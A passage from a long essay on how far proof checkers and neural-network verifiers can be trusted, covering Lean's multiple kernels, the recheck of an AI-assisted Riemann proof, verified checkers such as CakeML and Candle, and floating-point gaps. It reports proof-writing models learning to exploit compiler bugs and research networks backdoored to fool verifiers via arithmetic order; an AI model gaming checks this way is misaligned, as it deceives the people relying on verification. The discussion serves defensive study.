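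The experiment's results do not apply directly to proof checkers, because its inputs were random and the specification was new to everyone. A majority vote also fails when most versions agree on a wrong answer, whereas users of several kernels can require all of them to accept a proof. No more than eight of the 27 programs in the experiment failed on the same input, so requiring unanimity would have done very well.

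The Arena's results nevertheless show the same pattern on a small scale. Of the nine kernels that accept an invalid proof, six accept the same one, a test of the rules for nested data types. Two pairs among the six are evidently related, so the six represent four projects, with code in C++, Rust, Fortran, Lean and a language called Vow. Using different programming languages did not prevent them from mishandling the same difficult part of the logic. The official kernel also went wrong on nested data types in July, so it is useful to know how a second kernel handles them before choosing it.

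### What the bundled kernels have in common

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a strict mode that runs a proof through several kernels in turn. De Moura lists two builds of the official kernel and four other kernels. Con-leche and con-ron come with proofs of their own correctness.

| Kernel | Written in | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers |
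| Official kernel, hardened build | C++ | The same source as the official kernel, with a safer memory allocator |
| nanoda | Rust | The Rust compiler, with con-ron |
| lean4lean | Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime, and a method for nested types ported from the official kernel |
| con-leche | Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-ron | Rust | An algorithm translated from con-leche, and the Rust compiler |

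Four of the six therefore depend on Lean's runtime, which normally uses GMP, a common library for arithmetic on very large numbers. If GMP multiplied two particular numbers wrongly, all four could accept a proof that relied on the wrong product. Lean4lean and con-leche are also compiled with Lean's compiler, so they would inherit any hidden code in stage0.

Con-ron exists to reduce this risk. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust because de Moura and his colleagues considered it very unlikely that a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime would also occur in Rust's. This argument is good for the runtimes but slightly weaker for the compilers, because Rust's compiler and Clang, the C compiler that comes with Lean, both use LLVM for the last stages of compilation.

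All six kernels read the same export, so a fault in the export tool could give them all the same wrong theorem. They also implement the same logic. For most purposes, acceptance by all six is worth about as much as two or three independent checks. The official kernel and nanoda probably share the least, but they failed together in July.

### Rechecking the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof, which Alpöge released on 20 November, was the largest public test of this arrangement so far. It consists of 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled them all with Lean 4.33.1, which already had the July and August fixes, and began running one checker after another. By 22:05 UTC that evening Sutherland could report these results:

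| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | All the compiled files | Accepted |
| nanoda | The export | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, built from the latest source | The export | Accepted, in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, built with Lean 4.33.1 | All the compiled files | Accepted; five needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
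| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | The export | Declined |
| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | None | Unable to read the older version's library |
| Official kernel, two builds | The export | Still running |

The two kernels with correctness proofs declined because their copies in the current Lean release did not support one kind of data type that the proof uses. Con-leche's newest source supported it and took about two minutes to build. An important verdict therefore came from a program that Sutherland had just compiled rather than a release that other people had been using for months. Anyone can repeat the step because the page identifies the exact version of the source, but the compiler on Sutherland's machine was part of the trusted base.

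Sutherland recorded declines separately from rejections. A project that does this should decide in advance how many full acceptances it requires. Otherwise, a proof that the strictest kernels cannot read may end up depending on the most permissive one.

By the next day dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same export file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. This is in effect a reproducible build of the proof, and far more people rebuilt it than rebuild most software. The communities isolated the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two separate tools, the comparator and a similar function in con-leche, confirmed that the proof was of that statement. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers written in different languages accepted the export.

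Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, separately checked Alpöge's archive on the university's own servers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that all the files compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted everything. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. The next day Rubinstein ran the comparator on it in strict mode, and all six kernels accepted it after five hours. His computers did not allow the comparator's sandbox, so in principle the proof's code could have interfered with this run. Sutherland's runs used the sandbox and gave the same result.

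These checks are very strong evidence, much stronger than the two verdicts in the Collatz case. The checkers included current versions of kernels with proofs of correctness, and people at different institutions ran them on different machines. Alpöge also published the proof before anyone chose which checkers to use, so an attacker would have had to anticipate that choice, as in Wheeler's test for compilers.

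The checks were not fully independent, because Anthropic's Claude was involved in several parts of the work. Claude helped to find the proof, and it wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. There is no sign that this affected any result. It would be a serious concern if the only evidence were a summary written by the agent, but Sutherland published the export, hashes and logs, and Rubinstein published the scripts, so others would soon have discovered a false report. Dozens of volunteers would probably not repeat the work for a less famous proof, such as one about the safety of a pump.

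Readers cannot yet follow the whole argument themselves. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, but it proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean development for the rest.

### Who can afford a second opinion?

A check is hardly independent if only the proof's author has a large enough computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, compiling the proof used up all the memory on the post author's machine. The proof compiled after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has suggested that anything was wrong with that machine, but whoever controls a computer can in principle control what it reports, so a safety regulator would want to use its own.

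Rechecking an export takes much less equipment than compiling the source. Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory for the Riemann proof, or about 50 for con-leche alone, and many universities and companies have machines that large. But proofs are outgrowing the tools. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and concedes that the present method for outside kernels does not scale that far. The developers want a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed. Rechecking only the changes would save a great deal of time, but a kernel would have to rely on a record of what it had accepted before, and somebody would have to protect that record.

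## Can a checker be proved correct down to its machine code?

The correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron, two of the kernels that come with Lean, cover the source code but not the compiler and runtime behind the binary that does the checking. Researchers have extended such proofs down to the machine code for a few provers, but not yet for any kernel that comes with Lean. Two cases from 2026 show why the lower layers matter.

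### Faults underneath correct proofs

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes having a Claude agent attack it. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case an agent that knew about the proofs gave up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. It completed 105.8 million runs in about 19 hours.

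The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It found that lean-zip could crash on a malformed archive, because nobody had verified the part that reads archive headers. It also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, in the routine that reserves space for arrays. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then, and therefore every Lean program that uses such arrays, whatever anyone had proved about it. Gopinathan does not report that the fault caused any proof checker to give a wrong verdict. The verified code's clean record is impressive, but some of the credit belongs to Lean, which prevents most memory faults even in unverified programs.

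The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Native evaluation runs compiled code, and for one function that extracts part of a string, that code gave a different result from the function's logical definition on an extreme input. Anyone who used both could prove that the same string was empty and not empty, and from that contradiction prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The mismatch affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed a related memory fault within about three hours of the report and the mismatch within five days.

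The kernel had made no mistake. Native evaluation adds an axiom to the proof that in effect asserts that the compiled code gave the right answer, and this axiom appears in the printed list of everything the theorem depends on. The editor still displayed its usual check marks, so a user who checked nothing else would have believed the proof. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, but Rubinstein found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so this fault could not have helped it pass.

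*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) calls native evaluation "unsound by design" because programmers can give a Lean function compiled code that behaves quite differently from its definition. Mathlib avoids native evaluation. In a September 2025 discussion, *Question about verification of the C IR output* (Porto, 2025), Henrik Böving mentioned that AI models trained to write proofs occasionally learn to trigger compiler bugs of this kind. Anyone who accepts proofs from such a model should reject the extra axiom automatically, as the comparator does unless the user allows it.

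### Compiling inside the logic

Programmers often get a verified program out of a theorem prover in three steps. They write functions in the prover's logic, prove theorems about them, and have the prover translate the functions into a language such as OCaml. Around 2012, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens objected that the provers of the time supplied no theorem connecting the translation to the original. The OCaml compiler was a further gap. They started CakeML, a version of the language Standard ML, to close the first gap, and with Ramana Kumar and Michael Norrish they soon closed the second with a verified compiler. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project’s Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, explains how the parts fit together. For the pump's limit, the process would run as follows:

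1. The engineers define c(p) as a function in the prover HOL4 and prove that c(p) ≤ L for every p.
2. A code generator translates the function into CakeML source code, s. Each time it runs, it also proves that s computes the same results as the function.
3. HOL4 runs the compiler inside its own logic. The compiler is itself a HOL4 function, so calculating its output is a proof, which ends in a theorem of the form compile(s) = m, where m is an exact list of bytes.
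4. A general theorem, which the project proved once for all programs, connects the two. If s is free of runtime errors, m behaves exactly as s does, except that m may stop early when it runs out of memory.

Together these prove that any command the bytes m compute is at most L, and the theorem does not mention the compiler. The engineers would still need to prove that the surrounding program reads the sensors and passes on the command correctly. Myreen calls the exception for running out of memory an "irritating get-out clause". It does not affect this theorem, because a program that has stopped issues no excessive commands, but the pump might keep running on the last command it received. The project has since developed a method for proving that a particular program stays within a given amount of memory.

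Programs compiled with CakeML run at speeds comparable to those from established ML compilers, so the main drawback is the work of writing the proofs. The theorems can also extend below the machine code to the processor. Andreas Lööw designed a small processor called Silver and proved that its circuit description implements its instructions correctly. When CakeML programs run on Silver, the trusted base therefore no longer includes the processor's design, but it still includes the factory that makes the chip.

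### Candle

HOL Light relies on OCaml to stop a user's code from fabricating theorems, but OCaml doesn't fully prevent this. In *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), Hales mentions one feature that defeats the language's type system and another that let users edit the text inside a theorem after proving it. Candle is a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML instead of OCaml. In *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (2022), Abrahamsson describes a proof that no code a user types into Candle can fabricate a theorem.

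The theorem is that every statement Candle sends to one special output channel follows from the inference rules of higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses. The channel is necessary because a user can make any prover print text that only looks like a theorem. The channel's output is hard to read, but it includes the definitions and axioms behind each statement, so a doctored definition would be visible.

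Abrahamsson and colleagues first proved, for the source code, that only the kernel's functions can create a theorem and that theorems stay valid as they move through the rest of the program. They then proved that the part that reads and compiles the user's commands can never reach a state in which its behaviour is undefined. Finally, they used CakeML's compiler theorem to extend both results to the x86-64 machine code.

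The theorem assumes that the computer has loaded the right bytes into memory and that the processor matches its formal model. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, users also need a C compiler, and a short C file that they can edit determines where the special channel's output goes. A malicious C compiler could therefore make the program print a theorem that Candle never proved. The gap is small compared with the thousands of lines that the proof covers, but an engineer should still read the C file.

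Abrahamsson also built a verified checker for stored proofs in higher-order logic. It uses the same kernel and has a similar guarantee down to machine code. Since it only reads a file and reports whether the proof is valid, it suits an engineer who has received a proof from somebody else.

### Checkers for solver certificates

Many verification tools rely on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. When a solver finds a solution, anyone can test it. When it reports that no solution exists, the user has to trust the solver, and fast solvers are complicated. Modern solvers can therefore write a certificate, a long list of simple steps that leads from the formula to a contradiction, and a much simpler program can check each step.

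The CakeML project has built a checker and verified it down to machine code. If the checker accepts a certificate, the formula in the input file has no solution, so nobody needs to trust the solver. A 2023 version can check a certificate in separate parts. Other researchers have used the same tools to build verified checkers for vote counts and rounding errors.

A certificate checker can be trusted only if the code that reads its input is correct. *Dandelion* (2022) checks certificates stating that a polynomial is a close enough approximation to a function such as the sine. Inside HOL4, one multiplication took up to six hours, so the researchers used CakeML to turn the slowest part into a verified binary. But the parser they wrote to read in the numbers is unverified. If it misread a coefficient, the binary would check a different polynomial from the one in the certificate.

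Nobody has reported such an error in Dandelion, but unverified code that reads input has caused problems elsewhere and was the weak point of lean-zip. An earlier study by Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers and found 325 previously unknown defects. Only five were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, and all five were in source-processing code that the proof did not cover.

### Starting from a checker that people can read

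Jared Davis's prover Milawa is built up from a short proof checker, much as a compiler can be built from a small seed. The project's page, *Milawa*, describes this first checker, A, as one that people can verify by reading it. A then checks a proof that a more powerful checker, B, accepts only formulas that A would also accept. B checks a similar proof about C, and so on up to a complete theorem prover.

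Reading A does not show whether the computer runs it correctly, so *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Myreen and Davis, 2014) uses HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 2,000-line kernel follows that logic, and that the system running the kernel is correct down to x86 machine code. Together, these results prove that Milawa prints only true statements. Milawa's logic is much weaker than Candle's because it has no way to write "there exists". It can express the claim that c(p) ≤ L for every p, but much of ordinary mathematics would need awkward rewording.

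Mario Carneiro's Metamath Zero has the more ambitious goal of building a minimal verifier that can verify its own binary. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) sets out this goal and defines the x86-64 instructions and the few Linux services that the verifier would need. Any program may search for a proof, as long as it writes a complete certificate for the verifier to check. By 2022, according to Abrahamsson, Carneiro had formalised the verifier's rules and the processor, but no proof connected either to the program people ran.

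People use Metamath Zero anyway. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes plans to build a logic-teaching system around it, partly because one person can understand the whole verifier. Teachers can also add a new logic by writing a list of axioms, without changing any trusted code. Being able to understand the whole verifier is a good reason to choose it, but as with Lean's kernel, trust then rests on careful reading of the code, not on a proof that the binary is correct.

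In Porto's discussion, Niels Voss suggested verifying a Lean kernel in CakeML or Metamath Zero. Chris Bailey, who wrote the kernel nanoda, thought a fully verified path down to the hardware was still very far off. That is fair for Lean but too pessimistic for higher-order logic, where Candle is already verified down to its machine code.

### Checking one binary against its source

A verified compiler helps only developers who are willing to use it. Translation validation works with an unverified compiler, because it checks a single binary against its source code. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system core) with about 9,500 lines of C. Researchers had already used the prover Isabelle to show that the C code meets its specification. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended that result to the binary.

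They first tried compiling seL4 with CompCert. But CompCert's proof is in another prover, and its interpretation of the C standard might differ from the one in seL4's proof, especially where operating-system code deliberately breaks the standard. Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story*, adds that CompCert's output is slower than that of GCC, the usual compiler. Sewell and colleagues kept GCC and compared its output with the source in three steps:

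1. A tool turns each C function, as Isabelle understands it, into a graph of assignments, branches and calls.
2. Another tool works out, with a proof in HOL4, what the binary's instructions do on a formal model of the ARM processor. The result becomes a graph of the same kind.
3. For each pair of graphs, a solver looks for an input on which they give different results. If it establishes that there is none, the binary's function does what the source prescribes.

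For the pump, the solver would look for a proposal p that makes the source and the binary send different commands. Loops are harder because nobody can try every possible number of repetitions. A search program guesses how the two versions of a loop correspond, and the checking program tries to prove the guess by induction. A bad guess makes the proof fail but cannot make the checking program accept a false proof, so only the checking program has to be correct. Lean divides the work between its tactics and its kernel in the same way.

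The comparison succeeded for every function in the original proof, with GCC's optimisation set to level 1. The normal setting, level 2, makes seL4 15 to 20% faster, but the tools could handle most, but not all, of the code at that level. The comparison also left out about 600 lines of assembly code and the instructions that control hardware directly. Users have to trust the comparison tools, their solvers and the model of the processor, instead of GCC and the program that translates C into Isabelle.

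The seL4 Foundation announced a similar result for a 64-bit RISC-V processor in *RISC-V International and seL4 Foundation Announce New Security Milestone* (May 2021). But seL4 and GCC have both changed since the original work, and Spinale reported in September 2025 that the tools needed updating. A rewrite had a working checking program, but its search program was not yet complete. A verified compiler's theorem covers each new program automatically, whereas translation validation has to succeed again for every release. AI agents, which wrote the machine-code proofs about Signal, may reduce the work this takes.

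### How far Lean4Lean has come

Carneiro's checker lean4lean follows Lean's official kernel step by step. This limits its value as an independent check but helps with verification, because most mistakes found in lean4lean are also in the official kernel.

One of them was a soundness bug. To save time, Lean stores a number with each expression that records whether the expression contains certain variables. The number has a fixed size and can overflow. Lean checked for overflow, but after reporting an error it continued with the value zero, which meant "no variables". The kernel could then treat an expression with a variable as a constant and accept a false statement. Carneiro found the bug by investigating why he couldn't prove a theorem about the function, without running any tests.

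Lean's developers changed the program to crash instead of continuing, which prevents the wrong value from causing harm. But Lean's logic doesn't represent the crash, so Carneiro's proof still relies on an assumption that Carneiro describes as unsound.

Carneiro has proved that when the checker's main functions find that a term has a certain type, or that two terms are equal, this follows from the formal rules of Lean's logic. The proof holds only for a fixed collection of earlier definitions. It does not yet cover adding a definition, which every use of a kernel requires, or the rules for data types. It also depends on several conjectures about Lean's logic, which Carneiro published as theorems in 2019 before finding an error in the argument. The Collatz bug was in the rules for data types, so the existing proof could not have exposed it.

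Con-leche's proof gives a stronger guarantee, but it too stops at the source code.

| Tool | What the theorem guarantees | Lowest level covered | What remains to trust, besides the hardware and the prover that checked the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CakeML compiler | A compiled program behaves like its source, or stops for lack of memory | Machine code; circuit description on Silver | The definitions of the language and the processor |
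| Candle | Statements on the special channel follow from the logic's rules | x86-64 machine code | The operating system, and the C code that passes on the output |
| CakeML's SAT checker | A formula with an accepted certificate has no solution | Machine code | The formula asks the intended question |
| Milawa | Printed statements are true | x86 machine code | The models of the logic and the processor |
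| Metamath Zero, in 2022 | Nothing yet about the running verifier | None | The whole verifier, which is short |
| seL4 | The covered functions do what their C source prescribes | ARM and RISC-V machine code | The solvers, the comparison tools and the code left out |
| Lean4Lean | The main functions follow the rules, for fixed definitions | Lean source | Lean's compiler and runtime, and the unproved conjectures |

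### Who checked the proof about the checker?

The proofs about CakeML, Candle and Milawa are all in HOL4, which is also a program. CakeML's developers run HOL4 on Poly/ML, a compiler without a correctness proof. If HOL4 or Poly/ML has a bug, the theorem about Candle could be false. Checking HOL4 with another prover would leave the same doubt about that prover.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also limits what a prover can establish about its own logic, because a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Hales points out that proving higher-order logic consistent inside higher-order logic therefore needs an extra axiom. In early work on HOL Light that Abrahamsson describes, John Harrison proved the consistency of a weaker version of the logic without adding axioms, but he needed a larger universe of sets for the full version. The limit does not rule out a proof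 that Candle's output follows from the rules, because that is a claim about the program rather than the logic. Most soundness bugs in provers have also been in programs, so the limit matters less than it may seem.

The proof about Candle still has value despite the circularity. Candle can accept a falsehood only if it contains a mistake that the proof was supposed to rule out and HOL4 accepted a faulty proof in exactly that place. If the people who wrote the proof were honest, this would take an unlucky coincidence. The two failures are not fully independent, since HOL4 and Candle use the same logic and some of the same people worked on both. But there is no particular reason to expect a bug in HOL4's memory management, for instance, to hide a bug in Candle.

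An attacker who submits a malicious proof to Candle today can exploit only bugs in Candle, because HOL4 checked the proof about Candle years ago and the attacker had no part in writing that proof. An ordinary prover checks each malicious proof directly, so the attacker can exploit any bug in the prover. Sceptics can also repeat the HOL4 check on their own machines.

Attempting a proof is useful even to someone who doubts the final theorem. Fixing the overflow bug that Carneiro found improved Lean's kernel, whether or not anyone completes the proof about lean4lean.

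A proof about the checker doesn't help if its theorem states the wrong thing. If the formal model of the processor differs from the real one, HOL4 will still accept the proof, but the theorem may not hold on the real processor. People have to compare the model with the manufacturer's manual and test it against real chips, as researchers did with the ARM model behind seL4's proof.

### Does a verified compiler answer the trusting-trust attack?

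CakeML's theorem is stronger than Wheeler's diverse double-compiling in one respect. Diverse double-compiling can establish that a compiler's binary matches its source, but somebody still has to read the source for malicious code. CakeML's theorem rules out a compiler that adds a backdoor to the login program, wherever the backdoor came from, because the compiled code would behave differently from what the programmer wrote. Reviewers can read the definitions of the language and the processor instead of the compiler.

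The CakeML developers produced the compiler's binary without using an earlier CakeML binary. They had HOL4 calculate the machine code inside the logic, as in the third step for the pump, but with the compiler as its own input.

Poly/ML was still involved, however, because HOL4 ran on it. A corrupted Poly/ML could detect HOL4 and make it report a false theorem or write out altered bytes. Everyone who repeated the work with the same Poly/ML would get the same result, and no one has yet published a rebuild of Poly/ML from scratch. A verified compiler therefore makes this attack harder but does not rule it out. The attacker would have to corrupt a compiler that few people use, in a way that defeats one particular prover, before the CakeML developers ran their proof.

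The 2021 seL4 announcement claims that the microkernel will meet its specification even if GCC is untrustworthy. If GCC inserted hidden code that changed the result of a covered function, the comparison between the compiled binary and the C source would fail. Hidden code could still survive in the parts that the comparison leaves out, and the solvers used for the comparison are compiled programs, so they also depend on a compiler.

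An engineer who wants a machine-code guarantee for the pump's theorem can get one now by proving it again in Candle. The two-case argument takes a few lines, and the engineer can compare the printed statement with the Lean version by eye. A proof of several million lines is too long to rewrite by hand, so it would have to be translated from Lean's logic into Candle's, and the translation would also have to be trusted.

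## Does a proof about a neural network hold for the system that is deployed?

The pump's limit works whatever the AI model proposes, so its proof doesn't need to cover the neural network inside the model. Other safety properties do depend on the network. For example, the limit stops the pump from running too fast, but it doesn't stop the tank from overflowing if the network proposes too low a speed. Ruling that out would require a proof about the network itself. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the thousands or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and it has no readable source code.

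### What a network verifier proves

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs stay within stated bounds for every input in a stated set. For the pump, it might try to prove that the network proposes a command of at least m whenever the tank is between 90% and 100% full and the other readings are normal. Another common property is robustness, which means that sufficiently small changes to an image don't change the label the network gives it.

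Many verifiers calculate ranges layer by layer. For example, a network might take an input x between 0 and 1, compute two neurons, A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, x − 0.5), and output A − B. The property to prove is that the output is never negative. A lies between 0 and 1 and B between 0 and 0.5, so the verifier calculates that A − B lies between −0.5 and 1. This range is too wide to prove the property because the calculation lets A and B vary independently, although both depend on x. The verifier can then split the inputs. The calculated output range is 0 to 0.5 for x up to 0.5, and 0 to 1 for larger x. Neither range includes a negative number, so the property holds.

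The best tools use a refined version of this method on GPUs, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest for such tools. These tools have a much larger trusted base than a proof checker does. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA, and for some problems it calls Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. PyRAT, which came third, is closed source, and two other entrants need the commercial package MATLAB. An outsider can't rebuild the closed parts, and a bug in any of these components could produce a false verdict.

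The language for stating properties was also a weak point. Its first version had no well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different input. A new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

### How often are the verdicts wrong?

In the competition, a correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. But on hard problems the right answer may be unknown, and the organisers can usually refute a claimed proof only if somebody finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of image-recognition networks. No other team could find a counterexample, but the result was unsound because of problems with an external solver (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

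The 2026 results show a similar pattern. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the benchmark of this type, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues do not question the result, and ACT may handle these networks better. But it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so an independent check would be worthwhile.

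Zhou and colleagues work around the missing answers by planting counterexamples. They train a network to misclassify chosen inputs and to classify other inputs near them correctly, so that the quick searches most verifiers run first are unlikely to find the planted counterexamples. Their benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary problems so that developers can't assume every property is false. It exposed bugs in the well-established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

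The competition has used versions of this benchmark since 2025. Every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), so a tool could have avoided mistakes by never claiming a proof. The 2026 version has 60 problems, and five tools agreed on proofs for 14 of them.

Across the whole 2026 main track, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Five tools received none, including the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent. These figures overstate the number of false proofs, because tools also received penalties for missing or invalid counterexamples. For example, Agate's 955 penalties were partly due to a last-minute bug that made it output invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's penalty was on a problem that no tool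 solved, so it was presumably also for an invalid counterexample.

Some tools report that a property holds without claiming to prove it. SobolBox reported that 204 properties held, but its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound" because the tool only samples inputs.

Counterexamples can also be ambiguous. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. The organisers now run each counterexample through a fixed version of one program, and the input must satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on how a particular computer does the arithmetic.

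### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. A machine that kept three significant digits would round 1000 + 1 to 1000, so it would compute (1000 + 1) − 1000 as 0 but (1000 − 1000) + 1 as 1.

The same thing happens on real machines with larger numbers. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218, so

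(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1, and the trouble starts at 2⁵³ instead.

Each layer of a network adds up long lists of products. A CPU might add them from left to right, while a GPU splits the list among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed at once). The usual theorem about a network is about one that computes with real numbers and never rounds, not about any of these calculations.

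Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers prove theorems about something other than the deployed network. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

### Networks built to mislead verifiers

To test this, the three researchers took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a hidden component that made it give wrong answers when a sum was computed with a particular precision or in a particular order. They made five such networks, two triggered by precision and three by order, and ran the order-based ones in all eight combinations of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. A network's accuracy was 98.11% when the hidden behaviour was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. For one network on a GPU, changing the batch size from ten to one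 was enough to cause this drop.

They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A sound verifier should have certified none of them.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Settings in which it appeared | Configurations that caught it every time |
|---|---|---|
| A precision the verifier doesn't use | Whenever the network ran at that precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version to catch | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
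| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The hardest version did not misbehave in any of the eight settings, so one could argue that the verifiers were right to certify it. Szász and colleagues reply that it is hard to list every order a complex system might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. That requirement is reasonable for a network that customers will run on unknown hardware, but too strict when engineers control the hardware and can fix the order.

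All five networks were sabotaged. In a network that hasn't been tampered with, changing the order of operations normally affects only the last few digits of the output. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stronger result than they need, such as that a command is at least m + 0.01 rather than m. This margin should be enough unless the network contains very large weights that nearly cancel out. It doesn't protect against a hostile supplier, who can hide a component that changes the output by any amount.

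### Checkable proofs and safer arithmetic

To guard against bugs in a verifier, developers can have it write out a proof for a simpler program to check, as SAT solvers already do. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls checking a mature network verifier directly "close to infeasible" and describes the first proof checker for network verification that has itself been proved correct. It improves on Marabou's built-in checker, which is written in C++ and calculates in floating point, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. The built-in checker could therefore be affected by the kind of rounding error it is supposed to catch.

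The drawback is that these proofs scale poorly. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they take up a great deal of memory and that developers have to switch off some of a verifier's shortcuts because the proof format can't express them. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks proofs by 37 to 82% on average but makes the verifier 7 to 20% slower. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually, but they did not require them in 2026.

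Researchers have also begun to verify parts of the verification tools themselves. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) used the verification language Dafny to prove that one tool's method of dividing up the inputs is correct and always finishes. Their theorem is about a formal model of the method, not the program people run.

None of this closes the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited. Even if a perfect checker confirms a theorem about real numbers, the deployed network may behave differently. The verifier has to model the deployed arithmetic to close the gap. Szász and colleagues prove that range calculations like the one for A − B are sound if they use the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed network. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the worst one, which they suspect is computationally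 infeasible in general. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the worst order.

PyRAT's developers say it remains sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for GPUs. Szász and colleagues, who did not test PyRAT, mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. In this format, every number is a whole multiple of a small unit, so adding numbers gives the same result in any order as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold. For a small network in a pump controller, fixed-point arithmetic on a simple processor may be the cheapest solution.

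Large AI models need GPUs, so their developers would have to fix the order of operations on GPUs. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab made a model with 8 billion weights give bit-identical answers in 1,000 repeated runs. The answers had varied mainly because the order of addition changed with the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), the fix slowed the model by about 61.5%, and developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. Different chips can still produce different results. The method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) makes the output of one major type of layer bit-identical on three generations of Nvidia GPUs.

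These projects aimed at repeatable answers rather than proofs, but a verifier needs a fixed order too if its ranges are to cover the deployed network. Verifiers are still far from being able to use one on a large language model. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters.

### Can anyone rebuild the weights?

A verifier takes the weights as given, but users might also want to know whether the weights came from the training data and code that the developer published, much as they might want to know whether a binary came from its source. Training involves huge numbers of additions, and every rounding difference affects all the later steps, so two runs of the same code on the same data normally end with different weights. If a user retrains the model and gets weights that differ from the published ones, the cause could be rounding or tampering.

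*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, and most machine-learning software has a setting for this. A reproducible computation gives the same bits on different hardware, which is harder. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Random-number generators differ from chip to chip, and changing the number of GPUs usually changes the order of the training data.

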